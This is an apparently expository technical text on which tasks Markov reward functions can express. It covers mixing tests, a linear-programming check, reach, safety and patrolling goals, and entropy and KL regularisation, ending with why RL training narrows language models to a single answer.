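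So every finite environment in which the agent has a choice in at least two states has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function expresses. The condition is needed because in an environment with one state, a deterministic policy is just an action, and a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set of them. Abel and Ho's informal restatement of the 2021 theorem, that such a set exists for any finite environment, is therefore too strong. The theorem itself is only that some environments have inexpressible tasks.

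Abel and colleagues did not characterise all inexpressible tasks, though they suspected that a characterisation existed. Skalse and Abate's list condition now provides one for exact sets of policies.

### Finding the reward function, or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that, given an environment and a set of acceptable policies, either returns a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It uses linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity when all the constraints are linear. Value is the dot product of reward and occupancy measure, so requiring two policies to have equal value gives a linear equation in the unknown rewards, and requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality.

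The algorithm has four steps.

1. List the *fringe*, which consists of all unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to have a value lower by at least a margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, return those rewards, and otherwise report that no reward function works.

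(The rewards need limits, such as −1 and 1, because doubling all of them would otherwise double ε.)

For the loop task, the fringe consists of 11 and 22. The constraints are V(12) = V(21), V(11) + ε ≤ V(12) and V(22) + ε ≤ V(12). Adding the two inequalities gives V(11) + V(22) + 2ε ≤ 2V(12). Since V(12) = V(21) and V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22), the right side equals V(11) + V(22), so ε cannot be positive. For the set of 11 and 12, the fringe consists of 21 and 22. The two acceptable policies tie only if both roads from the shop have the same reward. With γ = ½ and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest margin is 4/3 × 2 = 8/3, reached when road 1 from the depot has reward 1 and road 2 has reward −1.

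Checking only the fringe saves a great deal of work. An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, but each differs in one state from only 30 others, so a set of two acceptable policies has at most 60 policies on its fringe. (The paper's bound on the size of the fringe, the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, is too low. It should also include the number of states as a factor, which does not change the conclusion that the algorithm runs in polynomial time.)

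It is enough to compare acceptable policies with fringe policies. Suppose every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy. If we improve an acceptable policy one state at a time until it is optimal from every state, its value from the start state never falls. The policy therefore stays in the acceptable set, because the first policy outside the set would be a fringe policy at least as good as the acceptable policy before it. So at least one policy that is optimal from every state is acceptable. All other such policies are acceptable too, because we can turn one into another by changing one state at a time, and every policy in between is also optimal.

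Improving an unacceptable policy in the same way gives a path that ends inside the set, so the path passes through the fringe just before it enters. That fringe policy is at least as good as the unacceptable policy, and every acceptable policy is better than the fringe policy. Every acceptable policy is therefore better than every unacceptable one.

For the looser criterion, the program drops the equations and compares each acceptable policy with each fringe policy. For the two kinds of ordering, it has one constraint for each ranked pair. "Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the length of the task description, which can be enormous. In the environment with ten states, for example, describing the task "anything except this one policy" means listing more than a million policies.

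When every state counts, an exact set can be checked without a linear program. One can list the actions that the acceptable policies use in each state and multiply the lengths of the lists. The set is expressible if and only if the product equals the number of policies in it. In the loop task, both lists have two actions, so the product is 4, but the set has only two policies and is therefore not expressible. The linear program is still useful for the looser criterion, for orderings, and for environments with states that some policies never reach.

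A negative answer can also help a designer. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using the algorithms to detect when the agent's description of its state lacks information the task needs. The loop task, for example, becomes expressible once the state includes the last road the van took.

### When only a few reward values are available

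The linear program may return any real numbers as rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that finding rewards that express a policy ordering becomes NP-hard if every reward must be 0 or 1, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle as an ordering. The puzzle is to set each of several variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Some clauses require at least one of three variables to be true, and the rest require at least one of three to be false.

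The agent makes a single decision. Each action leads, possibly at random, to an end state with a reward of 0 or 1. Two of the actions lead to fixed end states, and ranking one above the other forces their rewards to be 1 and 0. Each variable has two end states, "true" and "false", and an action that leads to each with equal probability. Ranking this action strictly between the two fixed ones forces exactly one of the variable's end states to have a reward of 1, which gives the variable a truth value.

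For each clause, a further action leads with equal probability to the "true" end states of the clause's three variables. If the clause requires at least one variable to be true, this action must rank above the action that gives reward 0. If the clause requires at least one to be false, this action must rank below the action that gives reward 1. Rewards that match the whole ordering exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

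The ordering is the difficult part. When every state counts, an exact set of policies never needs more than two reward values, because a reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for the others is enough.

### How often do random sets fail?

Abel and colleagues also estimated how many sets are expressible in small environments. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions and how much the policies in the set differed from one another. Except for the feature being varied, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets and ran the algorithm on each, under both criteria.

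In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. According to the paper, this is evidence that failures are not confined to contrived examples. The fraction of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger, and especially as they became more spread out. These trends may be specific to the environments chosen for the paper.

For sets of two policies, the earlier count gives the share that should pass the exact criterion. If every policy reaches every state, 10 per cent of pairs pass with four states and three actions, whatever the discount factor and transition probabilities. Adding a fifth state reduces this to about 4 per cent, and adding a fourth action instead reduces it to about 5 per cent.

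The steep decline with spread is not peculiar to the sampled environments. It follows from the rule behind that count, which is that a pair passes only if its policies differ in at most one state. To control the spread, the experimenters started from a random policy and built each further one by tossing a biased coin in every state and replacing the action with a random one on heads. If the coin never lands heads, the policies are identical and the set always passes. If it lands heads half the time, the second policy differs from the first in at most one state with probability 59 per cent. If it always lands heads, this probability is 11 per cent.

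In the experiments, many sets also pass only the looser of the two criteria. At least where every policy reaches every state, these sets must contain three or more policies, because a pair that differs in one state passes both criteria and, by the policy-improvement argument, a pair that differs in more states fails both. The paper's appendix gives a default of two policies per set but also describes drawing the number at random between 1 and the total number of policies, so it is unclear how large the sets behind each result were.

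### Learning from a constructed reward

A last experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward function that the algorithm constructs. It used the four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and one walled-off cell. With probability 0.35, the agent slips and moves at right angles to the direction it chose. The set contained two extremely cautious policies. In cells next to the fire, an agent following either policy chooses a direction that cannot lead into the fire and waits for a slip to carry it onwards.

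The experimenters trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience. They used either the constructed reward or the usual one, which gives 1 for entering the goal and −1 for entering the fire. Each run had 250 episodes of ten steps, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. After every episode they scored how closely the agent's current best policy matched the nearer of the two acceptable ones, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They counted only cells that the agent's policy would reach.

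With the constructed reward, the agents quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward, their average score levelled off slightly below 1. The comparison favours the constructed reward because the score measures agreement with the two policies the algorithm used to build it. The paper acknowledges that neither reward is necessarily better and that they convey different objectives. The result does show that agents can learn from the constructed reward in this grid. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it concerns only the values of finished policies. But to construct the reward, the designer needed the exact transition probabilities and a complete description of both acceptable policies, and a designer with that much information could have given the agent one of the policies directly.

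## Do reaching a goal, staying safe and maximising a long-run average pass the test?

"Reach the goal eventually" fails the mixing test, "never enter a bad state" passes it, and maximising a long-run average passes in some environments and fails in others. None of these tasks has a discount factor or a deadline. One step of the proof that mixtures of optimal policies stay optimal relied on the discount factor γ to show that D ≤ γD, where D is a policy's largest shortfall. Without a discount factor, this becomes D ≤ D, which is true for any D.

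### Reaching a goal

Suppose an agent may start in state A or state B. From either state it can move to the goal, where it stays forever, or to the other state. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of ever reaching the goal from each starting state.

| Action in A, action in B | Chance of reaching the goal | Expected steps from A | Expected steps from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| go, go | 1 | 1 | 1 |
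| go, cross | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| cross, go | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cross, cross | 0 | never arrives | never arrives |
| fair coin in each state | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The policies "go, cross" and "cross, go" both succeed, but recombining them can give "cross, cross", which circles for ever. Among deterministic policies, the task is therefore another case of "anything except one policy", so no Markov reward function makes exactly the successful policies optimal.

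An agent that tosses a fresh coin in each state does reach the goal with probability 1, because the probability that it is still circling after n steps is (½)ⁿ, which tends to 0. The same holds in any finite environment for two policies that each reach the goal with certainty from every state. An agent that gives both policies a positive probability in each state always has some minimum chance of following one of them all the way to the goal, and it can try again without limit. So closure fails only when some of the mixing probabilities are 0, as they are in a recombination. Decomposition also fails, because the coin-tossing policy is optimal and "cross, cross" uses only its actions but never reaches the goal.

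After crossing once from either state, the agent can still reach the goal with certainty. It fails if it crosses every time, but a list of allowed actions for each state cannot rule that out without also ruling out some successful policies.

"Reach the goal as fast as possible" passes the test. Let T(s) be the smallest expected number of steps from s to the goal, assuming the agent can reach it with certainty from every state. The listed actions in each state are those that achieve this minimum. Each one lowers the expected value of T by exactly 1. Since T cannot go below 0, an agent that takes only listed actions reaches the goal in T(s) steps on average, while one that takes other actions needs longer from some state. In the example, the only listed action is "go". *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) uses a version without chance, the attractor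 strategy, which moves one step closer to the target each time and so reaches it in at most as many steps as there are states.

### What discounting does to "eventually"

A designer might give a reward of 1 on arrival and discount it. In the example above this meets the looser criterion, because every successful policy has a positive value and circling has value 0. But discounting also rewards speed, so it can favour a faster policy over one that is more certain to reach the goal.

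Suppose the agent can either gamble, reaching the goal on the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ending in a dead end, or enter a waiting room, from which it reaches the goal with probability 0.01 at each step. Waiting is the right choice because it is certain to reach the goal eventually. The gamble is worth 0.9, and waiting is worth 0.01γ/(1 − 0.99γ). With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth about 0.50, so the agent gambles. With γ = 0.999, it is worth about 0.91, so the agent waits. But if the chance of leaving the waiting room is only 0.001 per step, waiting is worth about 0.50 even with γ = 0.999, and the agent gambles.

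Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, use an environment like this to prove that no discounted reward works for all transition probabilities, even if the reward may depend on the whole history. A reward works in this sense if every policy that is optimal under it also has the best chance of reaching the goal, which is a weaker requirement than an exact match of optimal sets. The result applies when the designer must choose the reward and the discount factor before knowing the probabilities. A designer who knows them can pick one successful deterministic policy and reward only that.

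### Staying safe

For "never enter a bad state", we can find the lists directly. We start with all the states that are not bad and remove any state in which every action has some chance of leaving the set. We repeat this until no such state is left. The remaining states form the safe region, from which the agent can guarantee that it never enters a bad state. For each of these states, we list the actions that are certain to keep the agent inside the region.

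A policy is safe from every state in the region exactly when it uses only listed actions there. If it ever uses another action, it may land outside, where it has some chance of entering a bad state whatever it does next. The task therefore passes the mixing test for every kind of mixture, and the reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for others expresses it. (If only the starting state counts, the lists apply only where the policy goes.)

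These lists are familiar from the theory of games on graphs, where a controller must meet a goal whatever an opponent does. In a safety game, the goal is to avoid the bad states. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) states as a theorem that a strategy wins from the whole safe region exactly when it never moves out of it. An algorithm can find the forbidden moves in time proportional to the number of moves in the game. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the resulting "maximally permissive" strategy as unique and memoryless. The result still holds when chance replaces the opponent, because guaranteed safety depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

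This does not conflict with Alur and colleagues' extension of their impossibility result to safety, because their designer does not know which transitions are possible either.

Safety still passes the test when the agent cannot guarantee it and can only maximise its probability. Let v(s) be the highest achievable probability of never entering a bad state from s, and list the actions that keep the expected value of v unchanged. If a policy uses only these actions, the expected value of v after t steps is still v(s). Since v is at most 1 while the agent is safe and stays at 0 once it has entered a bad state, the probability of staying safe for t steps is at least v(s). This holds for every t, so the probability of staying safe for ever is also at least v(s).

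The same argument fails for reaching a goal, because v is already 1 in A and in B before the agent reaches the goal. While an agent circles between A and B, it could still succeed at every step. An unsafe run goes wrong at a definite step, which fits the standard definition of a safety goal given in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025). Under that definition, every run that violates the goal has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it.

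### Most permissive strategies

Game theorists have also asked how much freedom a controller can keep when the goal is not safety. Bouyer and colleagues study *multi-strategies*, which allow several actions at each point instead of one, so the controller can have alternatives if an action is temporarily unavailable. A multi-strategy without memory gives each state a fixed list of allowed actions, so the policies that follow it are exactly the optimal policies for some Markov reward function.

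In the example with A and B, a multi-strategy can permit crossing in A or in B, but not in both, and still guarantee reaching the goal. So there are two largest choices of lists, neither of which contains the other. A reward function can express either choice, but the task accepts the deterministic policies that follow at least one of them.

Allowing strategies to use memory helps only partly. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz show in *Permissive strategies* that one winning strategy can always cover the behaviour of all memoryless winning strategies, but there may be none that covers all winning strategies. In the example, "cross at most once" covers every successful deterministic policy. An agent with memory could also cross any finite number of times before going to the goal, but a strategy that permitted every such number would also permit crossing for ever without reaching the goal.

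Since there may be no most permissive strategy in the usual sense, Bouyer and colleagues attach a penalty to each move that a multi-strategy blocks and look for the lowest average penalty. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) weighs permissiveness against the worst-case cost of reaching the goal. If each step costs 1, permitting only "go" guarantees a cost of 1, and also permitting a crossing in one state raises the worst-case cost to 2.

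### Patrolling

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles as an example of a goal that is hard to state as a reward. In the simplest form of patrolling, an agent at a hub can go left or right, and it returns to the hub from either side. Its task is to keep visiting both sides forever.

Both deterministic policies, "always left" and "always right", fail. A policy that goes left with any probability strictly between 0 and 1 visits both sides infinitely often with probability 1. Closure holds, because the hub is the only state with a choice and an average of two such probabilities is also strictly between 0 and 1. Decomposition fails, because any Markov reward function that makes one of these randomising policies optimal also makes "always left" and "always right" optimal.

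An agent that remembers its last trip can meet the goal by alternating instead of randomising. *Random Games* (Horn, 2008) studies how much less memory an agent needs if it can randomise, for goals that depend only on which states it visits infinitely often.

Anand and colleagues handle such goals by adding a progress condition, called a *live group*, to the lists. A live group is a set of moves. An agent that infinitely often reaches a position where it can make one of these moves must make one of them infinitely often. For patrolling, "left" forms one group and "right" another. For the example with A and B, a single group containing both "go" moves excludes only the agent that circles for ever. Live groups do not always capture every winning strategy. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) gives examples of randomising strategies that win games with simultaneous moves but break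 the corresponding condition.

### Long-run average reward

An agent can also maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited run instead of a discounted sum. In the example, a reward function can then express "reach the goal eventually". If the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a policy's long-run average equals its chance of reaching the goal, so the optimal policies are exactly the successful ones. The set of optimal policies for average reward is therefore not always closed under recombination.

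Ortner proves that tasks of maximising a long-run average are closed if, under every deterministic policy, the agent can get from any state to any other. He calls such environments unichain, a word others use for a wider class. Every recombination of optimal policies is then optimal, and so is any policy that chooses at random among their actions, even if the frequencies of its choices never converge. Ortner wanted this result because a learning algorithm that recalculates its policy from time to time may switch irregularly between several optimal ones. The theorem guarantees that this switching does not reduce its long-run average reward.

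His proof begins with four policies that differ only in two states, like the van's 11, 12, 21 and 22. The long-run share of time that one of them spends in each state follows from the shares of the other three. He deduces that if three of the four policies have the same long-run average, so does the fourth. For two optimal policies that differ in more states, he changes one into the other a state at a time, always making the best available change. The average never rises from one step to the next, and the first and last policies have the same average, so every policy in between is also optimal. Induction on the number of states in which the two policies differ then covers the other recombinations.

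The formula for total loss gives a shorter explanation. For average reward in these environments, it becomes

best average − average of the policy = Σ μ(s,a) · loss(s,a),

where μ(s,a) is the long-run share of steps on which the policy takes action a in state s, and the losses are never negative. Under Ortner's assumption the policy spends a positive share of its time in every state, so it is optimal exactly when it uses only actions with zero loss. Those actions form the lists.

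His counterexample, which drops the assumption, has two states with the same two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. "Scatter" gives a reward of 0 and sends the agent to each state with probability ½.

| Action in state 1, action in state 2 | Long-run average |
|---|---|
| stay, stay | 1 |
| stay, scatter | 1 |
| scatter, stay | 1 |
| scatter, scatter | 0 |

Scattering loses 1 each time, but under "stay, scatter" the agent soon lands in state 1 and never leaves, so its share of steps in state 2 is 0 and the loss disappears from the average. A state that the agent leaves for good affects the average no more than one it never reaches. Randomising does not help here as it did with A and B, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two actions at every step earns only ½. All this happens even though the agent can get from either state to the other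 if it chooses to. Ortner adds that the theorem still holds when there are states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.

As with discounting, mixing policies that tie below the optimum can change the average reward. In Ortner's example, which amounts to giving the van a reward of 1 whenever it takes road 2, policies 12 and 21 both average ½, but their mixtures 11 and 22 average 0 and 1.

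### Small changes of policy, large changes of value

An arbitrarily small change of policy can change the value by a large amount under average reward and in tasks without a deadline, but not under discounted reward. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and uses this difference to separate several of them. Its example is equivalent to the room that an agent can stay in or leave for good. Suppose the agent leaves with probability α at each step and receives a reward of 1 for each step in the room.

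| α | Chance of staying for ever | Long-run average | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 99.0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 91.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With any α above 0 the agent is certain to leave eventually, so "never leave" ranks the policy α = 0 first and all the others equal last. Average reward gives the same ordering. No discounted reward can, because discounted value changes continuously with α. Rewards far in the future carry almost no weight, and over the finite number of steps that matter, a small change in α changes the expected reward only slightly. So if all the policies with α above 0 had the same value, the policy with α = 0 would have that value too. The proof by Subramani and colleagues also covers discounted rewards that depend on a finite memory.

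This is a failure to express an ordering. The optimal set passes the mixing test, because it contains only one deterministic policy, "always stay". For reaching and patrolling, the jump affects the optimal set itself. In the example with A and B, an agent that crosses with probability 0.999 or 0.999999 in each state is certain to reach the goal, but one that always crosses never reaches it. Under a discounted reward, any limit of optimal policies must also be optimal.

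Subramani and colleagues point out that average reward cannot distinguish between two policies that differ only for a finite time, such as two routes to the same final state, while a discounted reward can favour one of the routes. They compare only policies without memory and warn that the results may be substantially different for policies with memory.

### Turning temporal logic into rewards

Researchers often write tasks of this kind in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The agent then maximises the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Using standard learning algorithms requires translating the formula into a reward, preferably without knowing the transition probabilities.

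Alur and colleagues translate reaching and safety tasks into average reward. For reaching, the reward is 1 on every step from the first arrival at the goal onwards, so it must depend on whether the agent has already arrived. For "visit b infinitely often", they prove that no single translation into average reward works in every environment if the reward depends only on when b holds. An agent might satisfy the formula but visit b so rarely that its average reward is almost the same as if it never did.

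Earlier work left open whether a rule could work if it was also tailored to the environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that such a rule works for every formula of linear temporal logic if the reward has finite memory. The memory is necessary. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. An average reward without memory gives the same value to a car that visits once and a car that never visits, because both end up driving elsewhere for ever. A policy without memory cannot perform this task, because it either never visits the station or keeps going back.

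Kazemi and colleagues (2026) translate a narrower class of goals into average reward so that an agent can learn without being reset to a starting state. These are goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate or put out of reach, such as patrolling. Standard average-reward algorithms require every state to be reachable from every other under some policy. Adding memory to the state can break this property, because the agent may be unable to return to some memory states, but their translation preserves it. Their optimal policies are deterministic and memoryless once the state includes this memory, but in the original environment they may need that memory.

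If every run has a fixed maximum length, the jumps disappear, because the probability of success is then a polynomial in the policy's action probabilities. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) translates goals for finite runs into a reward that the agent receives only at the end, based on whether the run satisfies the formula. The expected reward recovers the probability of success, but this reward also needs a memory of what happened during the run.

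## Can a reward function ask for random behaviour?

A Markov reward function can allow random behaviour but cannot require it. Skalse and Abate give "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" as an example of a task that such a function cannot express.

Suppose the opponent picks each move with a fixed probability. The environment then has one state and three actions, and a policy that plays action a with probability p(a) has the value

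Σ p(a) · R(a) / (1 − γ).

The value of the even mixture is therefore the average of the values of "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". If the even mixture is optimal, none of the three values can exceed this average, so all three must equal it, which makes "always rock" optimal too.

Like the task that accepts only a fair coin toss at each of the van's stops, this task is closed under mixing but fails decomposition, because it rejects "always rock", which uses only actions of the accepted policy. A reward function can't express it even under the looser criterion, which only requires acceptable policies to beat unacceptable ones, because under any reward function at least one of the three deterministic policies does as well as their average.

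### Opponents who adapt

Game theorists recommend the even mixture for rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who exploits any bias. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and the opponent knows these numbers. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent expects p − s if the opponent plays rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These three numbers add up to 0, so the smallest is at most 0, and the opponent will choose the move that gives it. The agent expects 0 only if all three are 0, which means r = p = s, while an agent that always plays rock gets −1.

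An ordinary reward for winning now makes the even mixture the only best policy. The theorem does not apply because the opponent's move depends on the agent's policy, so the environment is not fixed.

An opponent who reacts to past moves is different, because the state can include those moves. If the opponent always plays the move that beats the agent's last one, the agent can win every round by cycling through rock, scissors and paper, without randomising.

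### States the agent cannot see

Randomness can also help an agent that cannot tell two states apart. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses an environment with two states that look identical. Action A leads to state a and action B to state b. The agent earns 1 if it changes state and loses 1 if it stays.

Without memory, the agent can only choose a probability p of playing A. After the first step it is in state a with probability p, so its expected reward at each later step is

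p(1 − 2p) + (1 − p)(2p − 1) = −(1 − 2p)².

If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its expected first reward is 0. The fair coin, p = ½, is therefore the single best policy without memory. The values below use γ = 0.9.

| Behaviour | Value |
|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | −9 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Alternate A and B, which needs memory | 9 |
| See the state and always change it | 10 |

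The proof that mixtures of optimal policies stay optimal relies on the policy being able to choose separately in each state. This agent has to use the same probabilities in both states, so its value is not an average of the values of "always A" and "always B". Its best policy is random only because of what the agent cannot see or remember. Singh and colleagues also show that an environment with hidden states may have no memoryless policy that is best from every observation at once, so "optimal" needs a more careful definition there.

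### A bonus for randomness

A designer who wants randomness for its own sake can add a term for it to the objective. The usual choice is entropy, H = −Σ p(a) · log p(a), which is 0 for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. In an environment with a single decision, the agent then maximises

Σ p(a) · R(a) + τH,

where the temperature τ > 0 sets the weight of the bonus.

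To find the optimum, let Z be the sum of exp(R(a)/τ) over all actions, and let q(a) = exp(R(a)/τ) / Z. Taking logarithms gives R(a) = τ log q(a) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

τ log Z − τ · Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is 0 only when p = q, so q is the only optimal policy.

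With rewards of 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the optimal policy takes the better action with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. This policy scores 1.31, compared with 1.19 for choosing with a fair coin and 1 for always taking the better action. At a temperature of 0.1, the better action is about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If rock, paper and scissors have equal rewards, choosing each with equal probability is the only optimal policy at any positive temperature.

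In an environment with several states, the same formula holds in each state if we replace R(a) with the action value, which includes later bonuses. Every action has a positive probability, so no deterministic policy is optimal when there is a choice of actions, and decomposition fails.

This is consistent with the theorem because the bonus depends on the policy's probabilities, not only on the action taken. Subramani and colleagues call such objectives *regularised reinforcement learning*. They prove that these objectives can express some policy orderings that linear temporal logic, average reward and rewards with a finite memory cannot, and that each of those three can express some orderings that regularised objectives cannot.

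### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models often use a related term. A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Because the state contains all the earlier text, a policy can produce any probability distribution over complete answers, and we can treat each answer as a single action.

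Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, a model that already writes reasonable text. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of the new policy from π_ref. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus and an ordinary reward of β log π_ref(y) for answer y. Only the entropy bonus cannot be written as a Markov reward function.

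The derivation above now gives a single optimum, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to work out how varied the optimal policy is. If two answers have equal rewards, their probabilities keep the ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever β is. Suppose instead that two answers are equally likely under the reference policy but their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which the researchers describe as a common value, the answer with the higher reward becomes e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so in practice the optimal policy gives only that one of the two.

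In a small simulation with two good answers, one had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

The word "collapse" in the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. Suppose the reference policy gives correct answer X with probability 0.09, correct answer Y with probability 0.01 and wrong answers the rest of the time. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives X about 90 per cent of the time and Y about 10 per cent. Y is still rarer than X, but it is ten times as common as under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues propose making the two equally likely by raising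 the reward of the rarer answer by β times the difference in log-probability under the reference policy, which here is 0.1 × log 9 ≈ 0.22.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that as β shrinks towards 0, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with all wrong answers removed and the correct ones kept in their old proportions. But at β = 0 itself, only the expected reward is left, so any distribution over correct answers is optimal. A model that always gives X then does as well as one that gives both.

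### Exploring evenly

An entropy bonus spreads an agent's choices within each state, but even exploration depends on how its visits are spread over the whole environment, which is a property of the occupancy measure ρ. Objectives for even exploration are usually concave functions f(ρ), meaning that the value of f at a weighted average of two occupancy measures is at least the same weighted average of its values at each.

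We can scale the van's occupancy measure to add up to 1 and take its entropy. With γ = ½, each deterministic policy puts 2/3 on one road from the depot and 1/3 on one road from the shop, which gives an entropy of 0.64. A van that tosses a fair coin at every stop has an entropy of 1.33, the highest possible. No deterministic policy is optimal, so decomposition fails.

If an objective f is concave in the occupancy measure, its set of optimal policies is closed under coin-toss mixtures. The occupancy measure of a mixture of two policies lies on the segment between theirs. If both policies reach the maximum M, concavity implies that f is at least M on that segment. Since f cannot exceed M, the mixture is also optimal.

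The optimal policies of a concave objective need not be closed under recombination. Let p be the share of the van's departures from the depot that use road 1, and q the same share for departures from the shop. The objective −|p + q − 1| is concave. Policies 12 and 21 reach its maximum of 0, while 11 and 22 score −1. Among deterministic policies, this objective therefore expresses the loop task, which no Markov reward function can. A van that picks its road by tossing a fair coin at every stop also scores 0, although it completes a loop only half the time.

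An objective that depends only on the occupancy measure ρ cannot distinguish between behaviours with the same ρ. The entropy objective therefore gives a perfect explorer's score to the van that tosses a coin once and then always drives the same loop. In any single run, that van uses only one road from each place.

### Is a changing reward enough?

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows how to solve problems of this kind with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method minimises a convex function, which is equivalent to maximising a concave one. In each round, one algorithm computes a reward function from the average occupancy measure so far, and another looks for a policy that maximises this reward.

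For rock, paper, scissors, let the objective be the negative of the sum of squared differences between each move's share of plays and 1/3. The reward for a move is then proportional to 1/3 minus its share so far. Suppose the agent starts with rock and breaks the next tie in favour of paper.

| Round | Policy | Shares so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Next rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always rock | 1, 0, 0 | −2/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
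| 2 | always paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | −1/6, −1/6, 1/3 |
| 3 | always scissors | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The average reaches the even mixture, though every policy in the sequence is deterministic. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that, with suitable algorithms, the average after K rounds is within a constant times 1/√K of the optimum. An agent can achieve the average by picking one of the K policies at random at the start, or by using the single stochastic policy with the same occupancy measure.

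Despite its title, "Reward is enough for convex MDPs" concedes that no fixed reward function works in general, because every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, while an objective such as entropy may not. The same problem appears in the last row of the table, where rewards of 0, 0 and 0 make "always rock" as good as the even mixture. Reward is enough to compute a solution if it can change in response to the agent's earlier behaviour, but the designer must first state the task as a function of the occupancy measure rather than as a reward.

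### Why language models lose variety

Developers often train language models on problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this training often makes a model more likely to be right on a single attempt, but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts.

The theorem explains why the reward does not prevent a model from narrowing to one answer. Without a penalty or bonus, a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much reward as one that gives many different correct answers. Both are optimal, so the theorem does not explain why training so often ends with the model that gives only one.

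Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the learning process. They study a standard model in which training adjusts one score per answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, each answer's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The more common of two equally good answers therefore gains faster.

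Suppose a model starts with 30 per cent probability on correct answer X, 20 per cent on correct answer Y and 50 per cent on a single wrong answer. Solving the equations gives the following path.

| Correct answers in total | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 99% | 82% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% |

In the limit, X takes everything, although X and Y have the same reward throughout.

The algorithm determines whether this collapse happens, because expected reward is compatible with both collapse and a stable mix of X and Y. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, consider an ideal update, which finds the best trade-off between raising the expected reward and staying close to the current distribution. This update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so X and Y would keep their ratio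 of 3 to 2. Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that the collapse follows from the objective, whatever the algorithm, is therefore too strong.

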